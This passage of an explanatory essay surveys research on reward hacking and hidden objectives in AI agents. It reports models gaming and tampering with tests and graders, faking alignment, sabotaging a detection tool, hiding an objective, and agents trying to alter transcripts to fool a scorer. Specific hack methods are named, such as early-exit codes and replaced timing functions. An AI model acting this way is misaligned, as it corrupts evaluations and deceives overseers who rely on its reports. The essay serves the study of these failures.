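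In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment where agents could easily hard-code answers in this way or edit the test files. They compared three ways of detecting this behavior: extra hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little.

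Capable models also find less obvious ways to get a high score. Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in 2025, the evaluation nonprofit METR tested it and found reward hacking in about 1 to 2% of cases. In one task that scored programs by speed, o3 replaced Python's timing functions with its own code, which returned very short times, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date*. In another task, it found the reference answer that the benchmark had already computed and returned that as its own.

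Behaviour like this rules out a firm aim of doing the task as intended, but it doesn't establish that the model wants reward. A model that hard-codes three answers could equally be aiming to pass the tests or to get a high score. The clearest test for the aim of getting a high score is whether the model tampers with the reward directly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It edited that code in well under 1% of trials. This is evidence against a strong general drive for reward in that model, but the model was much less capable than current ones, and the low rate of tampering doesn't show why it chose its other actions.

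### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, found that reward hacks such as hard-coding test answers can affect much more than a model's code. The team gave a pretrained model knowledge of some reward hacks, either in its prompt or by further training on invented documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to hacking. One hack made the program exit early with a code that the test software treated as success.

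The model learned to cheat, as the team had expected. Around the same time, it also got worse on tests of other misconduct that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with people who had stated harmful purposes, reasoned about malicious goals of its own, and pretended to share its developers' values while reasoning privately that it didn't. When the team asked it to work on code from the research project, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

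After ordinary safety training, which used RLHF on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted over many steps. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

In the most informative runs, the team added a line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable, or that the only task was to make the grading script pass. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training, but its misconduct on the other tests fell by 75 to 90%. The team calls this method inoculation prompting, and Anthropic says it has started to use it when training Claude.

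The team's explanation is that pretraining links cheating with other bad behaviour. If the prompt forbids a shortcut or doesn't mention it, taking it is what a dishonest assistant would do, and rewarding it strengthens a broad tendency toward dishonesty. If the prompt permits the shortcut, taking it is ordinary obedience. The reward function was the same and the model cheated nearly all the time in both cases, yet the results differed greatly. This comes close to showing directly that a record of rewards doesn't determine the model's aim. It also supports the reply to Turner about pretraining, because the effect depends on what the model already associates with cheating.

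The experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the team told the model about the hacks in advance and picked environments where the hacks would work. Preventing the hacks also prevented the wider misconduct, as did more varied safety training.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provides related evidence, using 8,993 model-written tasks that vary in how harmful the cheating would be and whether there is oversight. Fine-tuning a model to cheat on tasks with minor harm made it cheat successfully much more often on tasks with serious harm. This spread is narrower, from cheating to worse cheating, and the model imitated examples instead of finding the hacks itself. Human reviewers judged that only 88% of the tasks meant to be hackable worked as intended.

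### How often current agents cheat

Independent tests in 2026 found very different rates of cheating between models. In December the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. TechCrunch reported on the tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises it. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests for shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats' on tasks* gives its results.

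| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok (4.7 in the Gray Swan test) | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini (3.8 Flash in the Gray Swan test) | 62.8% | 75% |

Claude cheated much less than Grok or Gemini in both tests, but each model's rate differed between them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found still lower rates. It gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. The rates ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. A model's cheating rate on one set of tasks is therefore not a reliable estimate of its rate on other work.

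An average cheating rate also hides how the cheating is spread across scenarios. If Gray Swan's 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model probably has a specific weakness that a developer could find and fix, while the second may have a weak general tendency to cheat.

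A model's tendency to cheat depends partly on its instructions and on what other agents do, as well as on its training. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes limit the cheating. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) reports experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which coding agents faced a defective test. They were told not to get around it and could report it instead. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing that a colleague's shortcut had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and identified the defective test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted shortcut.

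Training had finished before these experiments began, so the gap between 94% and 4% came from what the agents had read. An evaluator who tested the same agents one at a time, with no examples of cheating, might have concluded that they were honest. Approval of the shortcuts seems to have mattered too, but 59 of 172 agents still broke the rules when a reviewing model rejected almost every improper solution.

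Agents can also respond to the same discovery in opposite ways, which makes it hard to describe the group with a single aim. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports on 100 Gemini agents that Google DeepMind set to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, with instructions not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread within 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

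### What the Hugging Face agents wanted from the scorer

The clearest case of agents taking an interest in their own scoring is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that within hours of making contact with one another, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task.

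The agents inferred from a published description of the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had got the flag by the wrong route. They spent days looking for ways to fake a legitimate capture, alter the transcripts or tamper with the grading, rather than just submitting the flags. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", not by stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat.

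An aim of passing the scorer explains this well, whereas an aim of doing the task can't, since the agents already had the answer and knew that the route to it was illegitimate. They still weren't quite reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because they were trying to pass a test that gave no reward, and a test score doesn't normally change a model's weights. Training seems to have left them with a disposition to satisfy whatever marks their work, even when there is no training signal.

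Some details fit badly even with that account. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to help the others learn about the scorer, which we wouldn't expect if they simply aimed to maximise their own scores. The agents were also reading messages from hundreds of others who were already cheating, and Vaid's experiments suggest that this alone could have had a large effect. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and describes those agents as often unreliable.

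### Looking for an aim that someone planted

Behavioural tests can reveal an aim only in situations that someone thinks to try. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find an aim without knowing where to look. The team trained a model on invented documents stating that the reward models used in RLHF had 52 peculiar preferences, such as one for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The team then trained the model to act on most of these preferences and not to admit doing so.

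The model then acted on five preferences that it had only read about. So it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, which is more general than a list of habits. This is a deliberately built version of the high-score aim.

Four teams who didn't know the objective then had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain it. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective. The result suggests that access to the weights and training data matters a great deal, though one failure can't show that prompting alone is never enough.

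This is the best evidence so far that inspection can recover an aim that a model conceals. But a planted objective is easier to find than one that nobody intended. Its designers could state it in a sentence, so the referees knew the right answer. The training data also contained documents that spelled out the supposed preferences, and a team that found them had most of the solution. When reinforcement learning produces an aim by accident, no document describes it and nobody knows the right answer in advance. The aim may not fit in a sentence either, as the divided behaviour of the Gemini agents suggests. An auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden aim or the audit missed it.

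After an RLVR run, the closest equivalent to those documents is the record of rollouts and their rewards. An auditor can search the rewarded attempts for everything they share besides success, then build new tasks that separate those features from success, as Langosco's team did by moving the coin.
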